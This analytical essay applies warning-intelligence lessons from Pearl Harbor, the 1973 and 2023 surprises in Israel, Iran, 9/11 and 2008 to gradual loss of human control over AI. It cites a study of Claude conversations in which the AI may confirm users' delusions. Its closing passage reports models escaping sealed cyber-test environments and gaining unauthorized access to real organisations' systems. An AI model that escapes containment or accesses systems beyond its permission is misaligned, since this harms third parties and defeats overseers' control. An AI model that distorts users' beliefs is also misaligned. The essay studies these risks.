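Bayes' rule gives exactly how much an ambiguous signal should change the probability of a danger. The calculation uses three numbers: the probability of the danger before the signal arrives (the prior), the probability of seeing the signal if the danger is real, and the probability of seeing it if the danger isn't real.

Let the prior be 1%, and let the signal appear with probability 0.6 if the danger is real and 0.2 if it is not. In 10,000 situations like this, the danger is real in 100, and 60 of those show the signal. It is absent in the other 9,900, and 1,980 of those show the signal anyway. So 2,040 situations show the signal, and the danger is real in 60 of them:

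P(danger | signal) = 60 / 2,040 ≈ 2.9%

The signal is three times as likely when the danger is present as when it is absent, so hearing it roughly triples the probability of danger. An official who hears it should still think the danger unlikely.

The prior odds that the danger is real are 1 to 99, and each independent signal of this strength triples these odds. Signals are independent if seeing one doesn't make another more or less likely, both when the danger is real and when it isn't.

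| Independent signals | Probability of danger |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1% |
| 1 | 2.9% |
| 2 | 8.3% |
| 3 | 21% |
| 4 | 45% |
| 5 | 71% |

Five weak signals can therefore justify an alarm that none would justify alone. But suppose an analyst reads the same claim in five reports that all got it from one source. The last four reports would have appeared whenever the first did, so they add no evidence, and the probability stays near 3%. The analyst may not be able to tell this case from one with five independent signals.

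Signals that fail to appear are also evidence. Suppose an analyst checks ten independent indicators of this kind and sees only five. Each missing indicator halves the odds of danger, because its absence has probability 0.4 if the danger is real and 0.8 if not. Counting the five absences lowers the probability of danger from 71% to about 7%. Someone who collects alarming stories without listing the alarming things that didn't happen will overestimate the danger.

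The result also depends heavily on the third number, the chance of a signal when all is well. If that chance is 0.5 instead of 0.2, five independent signals raise the probability from 1% to only about 2.5%. The red parrot always predicts war, whether or not one is coming, so its warnings never change the odds.

*Probabilistic Warnings in National Security Crises* (Blum and Paté-Cornell, 2018) applies this reasoning to Pearl Harbor. Using documents from the time, it estimates that in late November 1941 planners in Washington should have believed there was an 85.5% chance that Japan's carriers would strike Manila Bay and a 9.5% chance that they would strike Oahu.

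The carriers then went silent. Naval intelligence took this to mean they were in port at home. Blum and Paté-Cornell treat the silence itself as evidence, giving it a probability of 0.8 if the fleet was in home waters or the open ocean and 0.5 if it was near one of its targets. A fleet bound for Manila would have arrived within days, so each further half-day of silence made Manila less likely and a longer voyage more likely. Even so, on 6 December the model gave only a 2.5% chance of an attack on Oahu within the coming week, because the low starting estimate for Oahu outweighed ten days of silence. They point out that a user cannot learn from such a model that its starting estimate is wrong.

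Their model still recommended an alert for Oahu on 2 December, because it took into account how bad each outcome would be as well as how likely it was. This part of the result deserves less weight, because they treated a missed attack on Oahu as 100,000 times as bad as an alert, and they say that no document from the period supports the figures. At that ratio, almost any chance of attack would justify an alert. Still, a small probability of a very large loss can justify a precaution. Copple similarly cautions that sorting warnings into ambiguous and unambiguous ones gives policymakers a false sense of security, because they may wait for a certainty that comes too late.

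### A test on conversations with Claude

The best available test of these ideas on AI is *Who's in Charge?* by Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), from Anthropic and its academic collaborators. They looked for signs that people were giving up their own judgment in conversations with Claude, Anthropic's AI model. They call a person situationally disempowered to the extent that they hold false beliefs about reality, make value judgments that aren't authentically their own, or act against their own values. One co-author, Raymond Douglas, also worked on *Gradual Disempowerment*.

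Sharma and colleagues mostly measured the potential for disempowerment, because a transcript seldom shows what someone truly values. For beliefs, Claude might confirm a user's delusion about a government plot. For values, a user might repeatedly ask whether a partner was a bad person and accept Claude's answer. For actions, a user might have Claude write every message to a romantic interest and send each one unchanged.

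The study used 1.5 million consumer conversations from 12 to 19 December 2025. A small Claude model screened out irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical work, and a larger one graded the rest as none, mild, moderate or severe. More than 95% of the larger model's grades fell within one level of a human grader's. That is a lenient test on a four-level scale, because a model could grade a moderate case as severe and still pass. The screening also wrongly removed about 10% of the conversations it should have kept.

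Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, a severe potential to distort beliefs, appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. The other two kinds each appeared in between one in 1,000 and one in 10,000. At a hypothetical 100 million conversations a day, a rate of 0.076% would be about 76,000 conversations a day. Moderate or severe potential of any kind was more common in conversations about relationships and lifestyle (about 8%) than in those about software development (under 1%). Software development made up about 40% of use.

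Figures this small call for care because, by Bayes' rule, even a low error rate can produce a large share of false positives when real cases are rare. If the grading model wrongly marked one in 2,000 harmless conversations as severe, those mistakes would account for about two-thirds of the 0.076%. Sharma and colleagues warn readers not to take the rates as precise estimates.

They also looked for actual disempowerment. In 0.048% of conversations, users appeared to have adopted false beliefs, and most of these users went on believing them. In 0.018%, users had acted against their values. Some had sent a message that Claude drafted and then told Claude "it wasn't me". Both rates are probably underestimates, since a user who regrets a message may never come back to say so.

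Even a perfect grader would face the ambiguity Wohlstetter described. Someone who asks Claude to write a difficult message and sends it word for word may be giving up a personal decision, or may be tired and pleased with a draft that says exactly what they meant. Sharma and colleagues accept that deferring to an adviser, or losing a skill such as navigating by the stars, doesn't necessarily disempower anyone. User ratings don't resolve the question either. Conversations with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment got a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than average, which might mean the help was good or that people enjoy being agreed with.

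The most striking result concerns change over time. Anthropic keeps ordinary conversations for only a limited period, so for the longer view the researchers used more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated, from late 2024 to late 2025. The share with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment rose over the year, with a sharp increase around June 2025, though it stayed below 10%. Sharma and colleagues do not claim to know why. Their paper suggests at least five explanations, and the last column below lists data that could help to separate them:

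| Possible cause of the rise | Evidence so far | Data that would help |
|---|---|---|
| Newer models encouraged it | The timing fits the release of Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4, but the rise took months | The same test prompts put to old and new models, or users assigned to models at random |
| Users raised more personal subjects | They did, but rates also rose within the riskiest subjects | Monthly rates recalculated for a fixed mix of subjects |
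| Users' lives became harder | Signs of vulnerability rose, but the researchers doubt that a whole population changed this way | Independent surveys of distress among the same users |
| Users grew more willing to confide in AI or ask its advice | This fits the rise in vulnerability | The same users followed for a year, with their consent |
| Different people left ratings, or people had fewer ordinary failures to complain about | The researchers cannot exclude it | A random sample of all conversations every month |

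Sharma and colleagues think several of these causes probably worked together. Only some of them involve people losing control of their own decisions. Any of the five would probably have produced the rise, so it is weak evidence for the worrying ones. If the rise had a probability of 0.6 when people were steadily surrendering their judgment and 0.5 when they were not, a reader who initially put the chance that they were at 1% should raise it to 1.2%. Ten news stories about the result should not raise it further, because they all report the same evidence.

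The missing monthly sample is the kind of collection failure Kahn and Levite had in mind, and it is easy to fix. A company could grade a random sample each month, store only the totals and delete the conversations on schedule. After a year it would know whether the rise extended beyond the people who leave ratings.

A rise in the rates that Sharma and colleagues measured would not show whether society was losing control. They describe gradual disempowerment as more permanent and structural than anything they measured. They link the two by suggesting that teams of people and AI may outcompete people working alone before AI replaces people outright, and that important work will drift away from human values if the teams' work doesn't reflect the values of the people in them. The theory is plausible, but the study covers private conversations, with the highest rates in those about people's personal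 lives. A clear rise there would reveal little about whether a benefits agency could still decide cases without its software.

### When nobody is hiding the danger

The facts about a slow change are easier to get than the facts about an attack, but harder to interpret, partly because there may be no single right answer. The analysts Wohlstetter studied had to find the signal among the noise in 1941, but each Japanese message had a correct reading because Japan had a plan. Historians could eventually compare the messages with Japanese accounts. By contrast, if officials at a benefits agency accept 95% of a computer's recommendations, the software may be very good, the officials may have stopped checking, or both. The same figure can therefore reflect both a better service and a loss of control.

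The probabilities are also harder to estimate. Analysts watching a foreign army can compare an alarming week with many quiet years, but nobody knows how often a worrying trend in the use of AI would appear if people were going to keep control. Two careful experts who agreed on all the evidence could put the danger at 71% and 2.5% because they disagreed about that frequency. More evidence of the same kind wouldn't settle their disagreement.

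Kahn says the real reason the attack on Pearl Harbor succeeded was Japan's secrecy, and the Americans had no easy way around it. Passive loss of control should be easier to investigate, because people who stop checking a computer's recommendations usually have no plan to conceal. An investigator can ask them, watch them or look at their records. This advantage doesn't extend to other kinds of loss of control, and even in passive cases the companies that hold the records may have commercial reasons not to share them. Outsiders could not have run the study of Claude conversations, for example, without Anthropic's help.

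When no one is trying to deceive them, investigators can run a test like the one with the water supply at Midway. They can add a few files with known errors to the benefits officials' workload and count how many the officials catch. Officials who still exercise judgment will catch most of them, while those who sign without reading will catch almost none. This test distinguishes between the two explanations far better than another year of acceptance rates would.

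Slow change also allows time to collect several signals, whereas the analysts of 1941 had about ten days of silence to interpret. But the signals have to be independent. If a company, a regulator and a university all use the same AI model to grade conversations, one flaw in that model will distort all three results in the same direction, so together they will provide little more evidence than one result would.

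## Fixed expectations that explain warnings away

A fixed expectation is a belief about the form a danger must take, held so firmly that people use it to judge the evidence instead of testing it against the evidence. More signals and better tests help people with such a belief much less than they help people who are unsure what the evidence means.

Ambiguous evidence would make any fair-minded outsider hesitate, but when the people responsible have a fixed expectation, they may discount even evidence clear enough to alarm an outsider. The economist Thomas Schelling described this habit in his foreword to Wohlstetter's book on Pearl Harbor, which the business blog SKMurphy excerpts. He wrote that planners tend "to confuse the unfamiliar with the improbable". A possibility they have never considered looks strange to them, so they assume it is improbable and feel no obligation to prepare for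 it.

A strong expectation is not a mistake in itself, because enough evidence should still overturn it. Suppose an analyst initially puts the chance of an attack at 1 in 1,000. Ten independent signals then arrive, each of which triples the odds. Together they multiply the odds by 3¹⁰, or about 59,000, which raises the chance of an attack to about 98%.

Two habits can prevent that. The analyst may find a harmless explanation for every signal, which amounts to treating each one as equally likely whether or not the threat is real, so the estimate stays at 0.1%. Or the analyst may judge each signal separately, starting again from 0.1% every time. Each signal then raises the estimate only to 0.3%, which seems too low to act on.

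### Israel in 1973 and 2023

Egypt and Syria launched a surprise attack on Israel on 6 October 1973. Israel's Agranat Commission, which investigated the surprise, traced it to a theory in military intelligence known as "the concept". *Political Priorities, Poor Intelligence Tradecraft, and the Suppression of Dissenting Views* (Hanauer and Connell, 2024), a study for the US nonprofit Institute for Defense Analyses, describes the theory's two parts. The first was that Egypt would not try to retake the Sinai Peninsula until it had enough air power to support a ground invasion, and the second was that Syria would not attack without Egypt. Military intelligence concluded that neither would attack for at least several years.

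Analysts fitted new evidence to this theory. Egypt massed troops along the Suez Canal and called it an exercise, and the analysts accepted that explanation. In the last days before the attack, the Soviet Union flew its advisers' families out of both countries, and military intelligence still rated war unlikely. An alert that May had ended without a war, which made it easier to believe that this one would too. The commission found that the available information gave ample warning, but military intelligence ignored it until the morning of the attack.

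The analysts were right that Egypt could not defeat Israel, but according to Hanauer and Connell, President Anwar Sadat didn't expect it to. He wanted to force Israel to negotiate over Sinai by trapping it in a war of attrition that it could not sustain. Better information about the Egyptian air force would have made the analysts more confident in the concept, because it would have confirmed their view of the military balance without correcting their mistake about Sadat's purpose.

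On 7 October 2023, fifty years and a day later, fighters from Hamas, the Palestinian group that governed Gaza, broke through the border and killed more than 1,200 people. Israeli leaders had believed that Hamas could not mount a large ground attack and did not want one, since it gained from work permits in Israel and money from the Gulf. According to a summary of the army's own inquiry by FDD (2025), a US think tank, intelligence officers regarded the Hamas leader Yahya Sinwar as a pragmatist, thought the fighting of May 2021 had deterred him, and concentrated on Iran and on Hezbollah in Lebanon. Hanauer and Connell collect many of the signs that officers dismissed:

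| What Israeli intelligence had | How officers explained it |
|---|---|
| A detailed Hamas plan for an invasion, code-named Jericho Wall | It was an aspiration |
| Drills that a sergeant in signals intelligence matched to the plan | They were for show, and the scenario was "imaginary" |
| Men with maps examining the border fence and digging holes, almost constantly by October | They were farmers |
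| Attempts to breach the fence, which mid-ranking analysts took as willingness to escalate | "It's not going to happen" |
| Dozens of Israeli SIM cards coming into use in Gaza just before the attack | It was another exercise |

Michigan Public (2025) reports that Hamas had activated a similar number of SIM cards at the same time the year before, so the activations were ambiguous. The plan alone didn't prove much either, since armed groups draw up plans they never carry out. But a group that repeatedly rehearses a plan probably takes it seriously, and the officers who dismissed the rehearsals don't seem to have said what Hamas would have to do to change their minds.

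The expectation also led Israel to collect less evidence. In 2021 officials cut the number of people working on Gaza in Unit 8200, the signals intelligence service, and paused its collection there at night and on weekends. The unit stopped listening to Hamas's handheld radios because it considered this a waste of effort, and the attackers later used such radios to coordinate the assault. Kahn and Wohlstetter disagreed over whether Pearl Harbor was a failure of collection or of interpretation. In Gaza a mistaken interpretation helped cause the gaps in collection.

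Official findings so far come mostly from reviews that the security services ran or commissioned. In November 2025, a panel of former officers reported that the army had "high-quality and exceptional intelligence" but failed to interpret it, according to i24NEWS. The panel listed six causes. Israel National News reports that the first was a "conceptual failure", meaning that the army's view of the threat from Hamas did not match the actual threat. The panel also found that the army had not adequately investigated the Jericho Wall plan. The chief of staff then appointed a retired general, Roni Numa, to examine how the army had handled reports of Hamas's intentions since 2018, according to The Times of Israel's *Ex-general to lead probe into IDF's handling of intel on Hamas attack*.

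Outside scrutiny has been slower. Israel's State Comptroller (2025), the government auditor, said that a court injunction had delayed the most important audits by about 15 months. On 25 November 2026 parliament voted 65 to 50 for a bill to create a state commission of inquiry, but the bill needs three more readings, according to Al-Monitor's *Israeli lawmakers advance October 7 inquiry opposed by Netanyahu* (2026). Until a commission reports, much of the detail comes from leaks and from interviews with people whose warnings turned out to be right, and these people have reason to remember their warnings as clear.

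### Iran in 1978

The Iranian revolution is a better model for slow change because it built up in public over more than a year. Protests against the Shah, the country's American-backed monarch, spread during 1978, and he left the country in January 1979. In August 1978, the CIA assessed that Iran was not in a revolutionary or even a "prerevolutionary" situation. In September, the Defense Intelligence Agency thought the Shah would probably stay in power for another ten years, as Lim recounts in *Why The United States Was Caught Off Guard On Iran*.

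In *Analysis of NFAC's Performance on Iran's Domestic Crisis, mid-1977*, a secret review for the CIA, Devlin and Jervis (1979) identify two beliefs behind this confidence. Analysts thought that the opposition would split, and that the Shah would use force if matters became serious.

Analysts believed the Shah would use force in a serious crisis, so they took his inaction as a sign that the crisis was not serious. The reasoning was valid, but only a serious crisis in which he still held back could show that the premise was false. Devlin and Jervis write that little except events that shook the regime's foundations could have made analysts doubt either this belief or their belief that the opposition would split. The two beliefs also conflicted, because repression would probably unite the opposition, and the longer the Shah waited for it to split, the harder repression would become.

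There were reasons to doubt that the Shah of Iran would crack down on his opponents in 1978. He had wavered all year, he said his commitment to liberalization ruled out extensive repression, and the United States was urging him to use as little force as he could. But the CIA's analysts produced no paper on whether he would crack down, and none mainly about whether his opponents could overthrow him. They all shared the plausible belief that he would crack down, and they could write about each day's events without examining it.

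The format of their work made this worse. In mid-September several items in a daily intelligence bulletin implied that the Shah's efforts to win over religious moderates would fail, but readers got them one at a time and had to draw the conclusion themselves. Devlin and Jervis observe that when contrary evidence arrives in pieces, people easily fail to notice that what is happening would have been unthinkable a year earlier. Quiet periods also misled people. A lull in mid-September apparently influenced a State Department draft that found the Shah no longer in immediate danger.

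Devlin and Jervis judge that analysts probably could not have recognized the danger much before September, and that better methods would only have improved the odds of recognizing it before November. Connelly, Hicks and colleagues (2021), who include Jervis, used computers to analyze the diplomatic cables and found that US officials in Iran reported the protests but did not stress how serious they were until too late, and that other events distracted Washington. The analysts' beliefs were therefore only part of the problem, and we can't tell from a single case how large a part.

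### Situational and fundamental surprise

Zvi Lanir, an Israeli scholar who studied the 1973 war, distinguished two kinds of surprise in his 1983 book *Fundamental Surprise*. In a situational surprise, people get a detail wrong, such as the time or place of an attack, and one more piece of information could have corrected the mistake. In a fundamental surprise, they discover that their picture of themselves and their relation to the world was false.

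A bank has a situational surprise when it guards its front door and thieves steal its money by coming in through the roof. It can respond by strengthening the roof. It has a fundamental surprise when it discovers that it has been insolvent for years while paying its managers bonuses for prudence. It then has to question its accounts and the people who approved them, but it may be tempted to fire a clerk and change nothing else.

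The US codebreakers who expected Japan to attack, but not at Pearl Harbor, had a situational surprise. Israel's surprise in 2023 looks fundamental. "We failed to realize that we did not understand Hamas," said Numa, the general investigating the Jericho Wall plan (Israel National News, *October 7th massacre*, 2026). Learning the date or place of the attack would not have corrected that misunderstanding. Israel had spent decades studying the surprise of 1973, yet Milshtein (2026), in *50 years and one day*, finds many of the same patterns in 2023, including groupthink, contempt for the enemy and more confidence in technology than in cultural understanding. Studying the mistaken belief of 1973 evidently did not teach officers to spot a new one about a different enemy.

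Technology can produce fundamental surprises without an attack. Langan Riekhof and Lin explain that Chinese engineers at DeepSeek got around US export controls on advanced chips with "hardware-aware" software. Such software exploits the features of the specific chips it runs on. Programmers had known the method for decades, but it fell out of favor while chips kept getting faster and cheaper, and outside observers began to assume that better hardware was always the solution. Langan Riekhof and Lin remark that the most deeply embedded assumptions are the hardest to catch because they don't feel like assumptions.

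They don't say whether this assumption mattered more than officials' lack of contact with AI researchers. More meetings would have given officials better facts, but those facts would have helped only if officials were willing to doubt how much the export controls could achieve. Their belief in the controls was part of how they saw American power.

### Two expectations about AI

People watching for a gradual loss of control over AI could be misled in the same way if they expect a sudden revolt and take its absence as evidence that they are still in control. Expecting a revolt is reasonable for active loss of control, and it justifies testing AI systems for deception and resistance to shutdown.

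A year without an AI revolt is almost certain whether people are keeping control or gradually ceasing to exercise oversight. A quiet year is therefore almost no evidence of which is happening, and ten quiet years are little more. Someone waiting for software to rebel would see no sign of trouble at the imaginary benefits agency, where officials sign hundreds of unread decisions a day. Expecting a revolt could also affect which evidence people collect, as a fixed expectation did in Gaza. A government that expected one might pay to test AI models but never check whether its agencies could work without them.

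Someone who holds this view might fairly reply that money is limited and should go first to preventing a revolt, which would be the worse disaster. Israel's focus on Hezbollah and Iran was partly a judgment of the same kind. But ranking one danger above another is not evidence that the lower-ranked danger is absent.

People may also expect that regulators, courts or voters would act if humans were really losing control of AI, and conclude from their inaction that humans are not losing control. This reasoning has the same form as the belief about the Shah. The expectation has more support, though, because many different people could intervene, and workers and voters have often resisted technologies that threatened them.

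But having many possible rescuers can also be a weakness. Schelling's list of the causes of surprise includes contingencies "that everyone assumes somebody else is taking care of". Regulators and judges may each take the other's silence as reassurance. Waiting may also make intervention harder, as it did for the Shah, if institutions come to depend on AI as the gradual disempowerment argument predicts.

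People can test this expectation long before a crisis by asking which body would step in, what powers it has and who would do the work. They can then hold a drill in which the benefits agency decides a week of cases without its software. If the agency can't do it, a regulator who wanted to switch the software off would have nothing to replace it with.

Numa gave a small real example of how an organization might lose such a fallback. He was shocked that serious people in Israeli units believed speech-to-text software could replace listeners who knew Arabic and the culture behind it. This one general's remark doesn't establish how many listeners the army replaced, but an army that replaced them would lose the people best able to tell it what the software had missed.

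### Seeing loss of control everywhere

A watcher can also be too ready to see danger. In 2002 US intelligence agencies judged that Iraq had continued its programs for weapons of mass destruction. They had grounds for this, Langan Riekhof and Lin note, because Saddam Hussein had used such weapons before, practiced deception and repeatedly obstructed inspectors. After the invasion, US forces found no evidence of the programs. Jervis's *Why Intelligence Fails* examines this case together with Iran, where analysts missed a real danger. Past deception makes false alarms like the one over Iraq easier, because an analyst who expects concealment can treat an empty warehouse as a sign that the weapons are well hidden.

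Someone convinced that people are losing control of AI could reason in the same way. They could conclude that officials who accept the software's recommendations have stopped thinking, but also that the software is out of hand if officials often overrule it. They could take public complaints as evidence that AI is harming people, and public contentment as evidence that people have become too dependent to notice. They would raise the alarm whatever happened, so nobody could learn anything from the alarm.

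The theory of gradual disempowerment is open to this misuse because it allows for human influence to decline while life improves. Anyone who believes that influence is declining should be able to describe what keeping control would look like. For example, officials might catch most of the errors that auditors plant in their files, or a legislature might be able to withdraw an AI system and keep it withdrawn. Devlin and Jervis concede that the dominant view is usually correct, or at least closer to the truth than many of the alternatives. Much of the work that organizations hand to software will probably turn out to be ordinary delegation, and anyone watching for a loss of control needs a way to recognize it.

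### How well the remedies work

After 1973, Israel created a devil's advocate unit in military intelligence to argue against prevailing assessments. By 2023, Hanauer and Connell report, the unit consisted of one civilian and a small number of reservists. By his own account, its head warned senior officials in writing on 21 and 26 September 2023 that Hamas would soon start a confrontation. He says he also made the case to the head of military intelligence on 27 September, but the prevailing assessment did not change.

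The unit did what Israel had created it to do, but it made no difference. A unit ordered to disagree will do so whether or not the majority is right, so officials have to weigh its arguments, and those with firm beliefs are the least inclined to do that. Hanauer and Connell doubt that any number of staff would have persuaded Israel's military leaders.

Langan Riekhof and Lin recommend a devil's advocate for policymakers, who would press them to prepare for events that seem unlikely. They offer no evidence that this works, but it requires less of officials, who can approve a contingency plan without believing the contingency will happen.

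Structured analytic techniques are step-by-step procedures for making analysts consider alternatives. One of the best known is the Analysis of Competing Hypotheses, or ACH, which the CIA veteran Richards Heuer developed. The analyst lists the plausible hypotheses, marks whether each piece of evidence is consistent with each hypothesis, and favors the one with the least evidence against it. At the benefits agency, the high acceptance rate would fit either explanation, so it wouldn't help an analyst choose between them. But if officials missed planted errors, that would count against the view that they are still checking.

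Hanauer and Connell think such techniques would have helped Israeli analysts, and they cite a RAND study in which intelligence reports that used them covered a broader range of outcomes. But covering more outcomes doesn't necessarily make a report more accurate, and controlled trials of ACH have been disappointing. In *Boosting intelligence analysts' judgment accuracy*, Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami (2018) gave a probability task to two groups of intelligence analysts from the same cohort. One group had recently trained in ACH and used it. The other had no ACH training and was not told to use any particular method. The ACH group was better at assessing how useful each piece of information was. But its probabilities were marginally less accurate and also less coherent, meaning that they broke rules such as the requirement that the chances of all possible outcomes add up to 100%.

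Karvetski and Mandel (2023), in *Coherence of probability judgments from uncertain evidence*, cite another experiment, by the intelligence scholar Martha Whitesmith, in which ACH did not reduce confirmation bias. ACH was meant to correct this bias, which is the tendency to seek or interpret evidence in ways that support what one already believes. Dhami, Belton and Mandel (2019), in *The "analysis of competing hypotheses" in intelligence analysis*, explain that the method's results can depart from Bayes' rule when some hypotheses start out much more likely than others. This is normal in warning, where the danger usually starts out improbable.

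These experiments used set tasks, so they don't rule out a benefit for a team that has held the same belief for years. But they do mean that an organization shouldn't treat using ACH as proof that it has dealt with its biases. AI tools aren't a sure remedy either. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Surprise*, Brenner (2026) expects AI to improve short-term political forecasting but argues that governments cannot rely on it for judgment and that people will still misread information.

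Devlin and Jervis recommended that analysts make sharp, explicit predictions. The aim was to help analysts see what their own beliefs implied, more than to score them. This addresses the fault in the Iranian case directly, because an analyst who writes down what should happen next can notice when it doesn't. The same discipline applies to optimists and pessimists about AI, as with these beliefs about the benefits agency:

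| Belief | What its holder should expect | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Officials still exercise judgment | They catch most planted errors | They miss most of them in two audits running |
| Someone would step in | A named body can suspend the software and keep benefits flowing in a drill | No body accepts the job, or the drill fails |
| The agency has already lost control | Officials miss planted errors and cannot decide cases by hand | They catch most errors and the drill succeeds |

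Devlin and Jervis drew this lesson from a single failure and did not test it, so the argument for explicit predictions rests on how well such predictions address the fault in the analysis. The predictions also have to be precise. On 8 September 1978 the Shah's soldiers fired on a crowd in Tehran and killed many people. An analyst who had predicted only that the Shah would use force could have marked the prediction correct, although the protests continued and he left Iran about four months later. A prediction that force would end the protests by a stated date that autumn would have failed while there was still time to reconsider.

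## Information lost inside and between organizations

An analyst who writes down a prediction can notice when it fails, but usually can't order a response. News of the failure has to reach someone who can, who may be several levels up or in another organization. Filtering is the loss, delay or softening of information between the people who observe it and the people who decide. It can make a warning fail even when the signal is clear and nobody holds a fixed expectation.

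Organizations lose information in four main ways. Suppose three clinics treat the same patient, whose medicines are slowly poisoning her in combination:

- Secrecy: privacy rules stop one clinic from sending its notes to the others.
- Separate mandates: the kidney clinic checks her kidneys, the heart clinic checks her heart, and each finds only a slight change.
- Softening on the way up: a nurse writes that she is badly confused, a junior doctor reports some confusion, and the senior doctor hears that she is tired.
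- No duty to combine: all three sets of notes are in one database, but it is nobody's job to read them together.

Small losses at each level of an organization compound. If worrying reports must go through four managers, and each manager passes on four out of five, only about 41% reach the top (0.8⁴ ≈ 0.41).

### The leads before 11 September 2001

On 11 September 2001, al-Qaida hijackers crashed four airliners and killed nearly 3,000 people in New York, at the Pentagon and in Pennsylvania. In its 2004 report, the bipartisan 9/11 Commission traced several leads that might have exposed part of the plot.

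On 10 July 2001 Kenneth Williams, an FBI agent in Phoenix, wrote to headquarters and to the New York field office. He had noticed how many of the men he was investigating were taking aviation courses, and suspected that Osama bin Laden was sending students to American flight schools. He suggested that the FBI list the schools, get to know their staff and seek students' visa records. Nobody acted on the memo. It was addressed to the heads of two headquarters units, among others, but neither of them saw it until after the September 11 attacks.

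In mid-August a flight school in Minnesota told the FBI about Zacarias Moussaoui, a student with little flying experience who wanted to learn to handle a jumbo jet. Agents arrested him on 16 August for an immigration violation and wanted to search his laptop. The warrant they wanted required evidence linking him to a foreign power or terrorist group, and headquarters thought the evidence was too thin. The head of the unit that handled their request had not seen the Phoenix memo.

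Coleen Rowley, a lawyer in the Minneapolis office, later accused a headquarters supervisor of weakening the wording of the request, which never reached the court. The Justice Department's inspector general criticized the handling of the case but did not find intentional misconduct. On 23 August the CIA's director, George Tenet, received a briefing on Moussaoui titled "Islamic Extremist Learns to Fly". The Commission found no evidence that anyone had briefed the acting director of the FBI about Moussaoui, even though FBI agents were holding him.

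In January 2000 the CIA followed two al-Qaida suspects, Khalid al-Mihdhar and Nawaf al-Hazmi, to a meeting in Malaysia. Both men were later on the plane that hit the Pentagon. By March 2000 the CIA knew that Hazmi had flown on to Los Angeles, but it did not put the pair on the government's watchlist until late August 2001. The FBI then gave the search for Mihdhar to a single agent and marked it routine. When a criminal investigator in New York asked to help, an FBI analyst refused because of "the wall", a set of rules separating intelligence from criminal investigations. The Commission concluded that she had misread the rules, so she restricted information more than the law required.

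Separate mandates could weaken even an order from the top. In December 1998 Tenet wrote in a memo that "we are at war" with bin Laden's network and that he wanted no resources spared. According to the Commission, the head of the National Security Agency thought the memo applied only to the CIA, while CIA officials, who believed they were already doing all they could, thought it was for everyone else.

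These leads are easy to overrate in hindsight. The Commission did not think prompt action on the Phoenix memo would have uncovered the plot, partly because Williams was more worried about bombs on planes than about suicide pilots. But it thought the memo might have led headquarters to take Moussaoui more seriously a month later. President Bush's briefing of 6 August mentioned about 70 full FBI investigations related to bin Laden, so anyone combining leads would have had many others to consider.

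### How far organization explains the failure

In *Spying Blind* (2007), the political scientist Amy Zegart counts 23 occasions when the CIA or the FBI might have disrupted the September 11 plot. She blames the agencies' structures, cultures and incentives rather than individual mistakes. The FBI's 56 field offices largely ran their own cases and valued convictions, so no one was clearly responsible for acting on a memo about a national pattern. The bureau made counterterrorism a top priority in 1998, but in 2001 only about 6% of its staff worked on it.

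Zegart also shows that people had pointed out such problems in advance. Between the end of the Cold War and the attacks, a dozen studies made 340 recommendations for improving US intelligence. The government fully carried out 35 of them and did nothing about 268.

Paul Pillar, a former deputy head of the CIA's counterterrorism center, disputes the claim that the agencies failed to adapt. The CIA set up a unit devoted to bin Laden in 1996 and repeatedly warned political leaders of the danger. Pillar thinks critics should look harder at what those leaders did. Davis likewise thinks strategic warning got through. The judge and legal scholar Richard Posner argued in 2005 that some surprise attacks will succeed against any organization, and that centralizing intelligence could make matters worse by reducing the variety of views.

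Zegart's counts are rough evidence. The 340 recommendations were not equally good or important, and her list of missed chances lacks a comparison with plots the same agencies stopped. The Commission's report contains one such comparison. In December 1999 a customs inspector caught a man bringing explosives across the Canadian border, and for several weeks around the millennium, senior officials met constantly and agencies, even the FBI, shared information freely. The structure of the agencies had not changed, but senior officials had demanded the information and the agencies produced it.

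This weakens the claim that structure alone caused the failure, but it is less reassuring for anyone watching for a slow change, because the millennium gave officials a date to prepare for and they returned to their usual habits once it had passed. Nobody can keep up that effort against a danger that may take twenty years to develop.

### The financial crisis of 2007 to 2008

The financial crisis is a closer match for a gradual loss of control. It built up over years, nobody planned it, and much of the evidence was public. American lenders made risky home loans, which banks packaged into securities and sold around the world. When house prices fell and borrowers stopped paying, the losses spread through institutions that few people had thought of as connected. Lehman Brothers, a large investment bank, failed on 15 September 2008.

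The International Monetary Fund exists partly to warn its member countries of economic dangers. In 2011 its Independent Evaluation Office examined the Fund's work from 2004 to 2007 and found few clear warnings of the coming financial crisis. The office blamed groupthink and a belief that large rich economies were unlikely to have a major crisis, the kind of fixed expectation that misled Israeli intelligence. It also blamed departments for working in isolation and a review process that did not connect their findings. The Fund's report on financial stability discussed some of the risks, while its better-known report on the world economy remained optimistic.

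Part of the problem was that staff softened their criticism. They told the evaluators that there were limits on how far they could criticize the Fund's largest shareholders, such as the United States. Raghuram Rajan, the Fund's chief economist, warned in an August 2005 speech that new financial products might have made the financial system more fragile. The evaluators found that, despite his rank, his warning did not influence the Fund's main publications or its program of work.

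*Seeing Like the Fed* (2017), by the sociologists Neil Fligstein, Jonah Stuart Brundage and Michael Schultz, examines a case in which decision makers already had most of the relevant information. The Federal Reserve, the US central bank, releases full transcripts of its interest-rate meetings after about five years. The sociologists read those from the years before the 2008 financial crisis and used software to find groups of words that tended to occur together. The committee discussed both housing and financial markets, but it struggled to link foreclosures to the securities built on mortgages, and those securities to the wider economy. The sociologists attribute this to macroeconomic theory, which was the committee's main way of making sense of events and had little room for such links. On 16 September 2008, the day after Lehman Brothers failed, the committee left interest rates unchanged.

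The explanation involves both fixed expectations and filtering, and transcripts can't fully separate the two because they record what members said, not everything they thought. Still, the case shows that bringing people together is not enough if they sort what they know into categories that keep them from connecting it.

In November 2008, Queen Elizabeth II asked economists in London why nobody had noticed the financial crisis coming. The British Academy replied the following July that most people had been doing their own jobs well but had failed to see that their work added up to a set of imbalances "over which no single authority had jurisdiction". A gradual loss of control over AI could go unnoticed for the same reason, but it might not end in an obvious collapse as the financial crisis did.

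### What Anthropic found in its own records

A company can also overlook information it already holds. AI developers test how well their models can break into computer systems, usually in sealed environments with no internet connection. On 21 July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that some of its models had escaped such an environment and entered another company's systems, those of Hugging Face. Two days later Anthropic began searching its own test records, according to its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). It reviewed 141,006 past runs and by the next day had found three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorized access to real organizations' systems.

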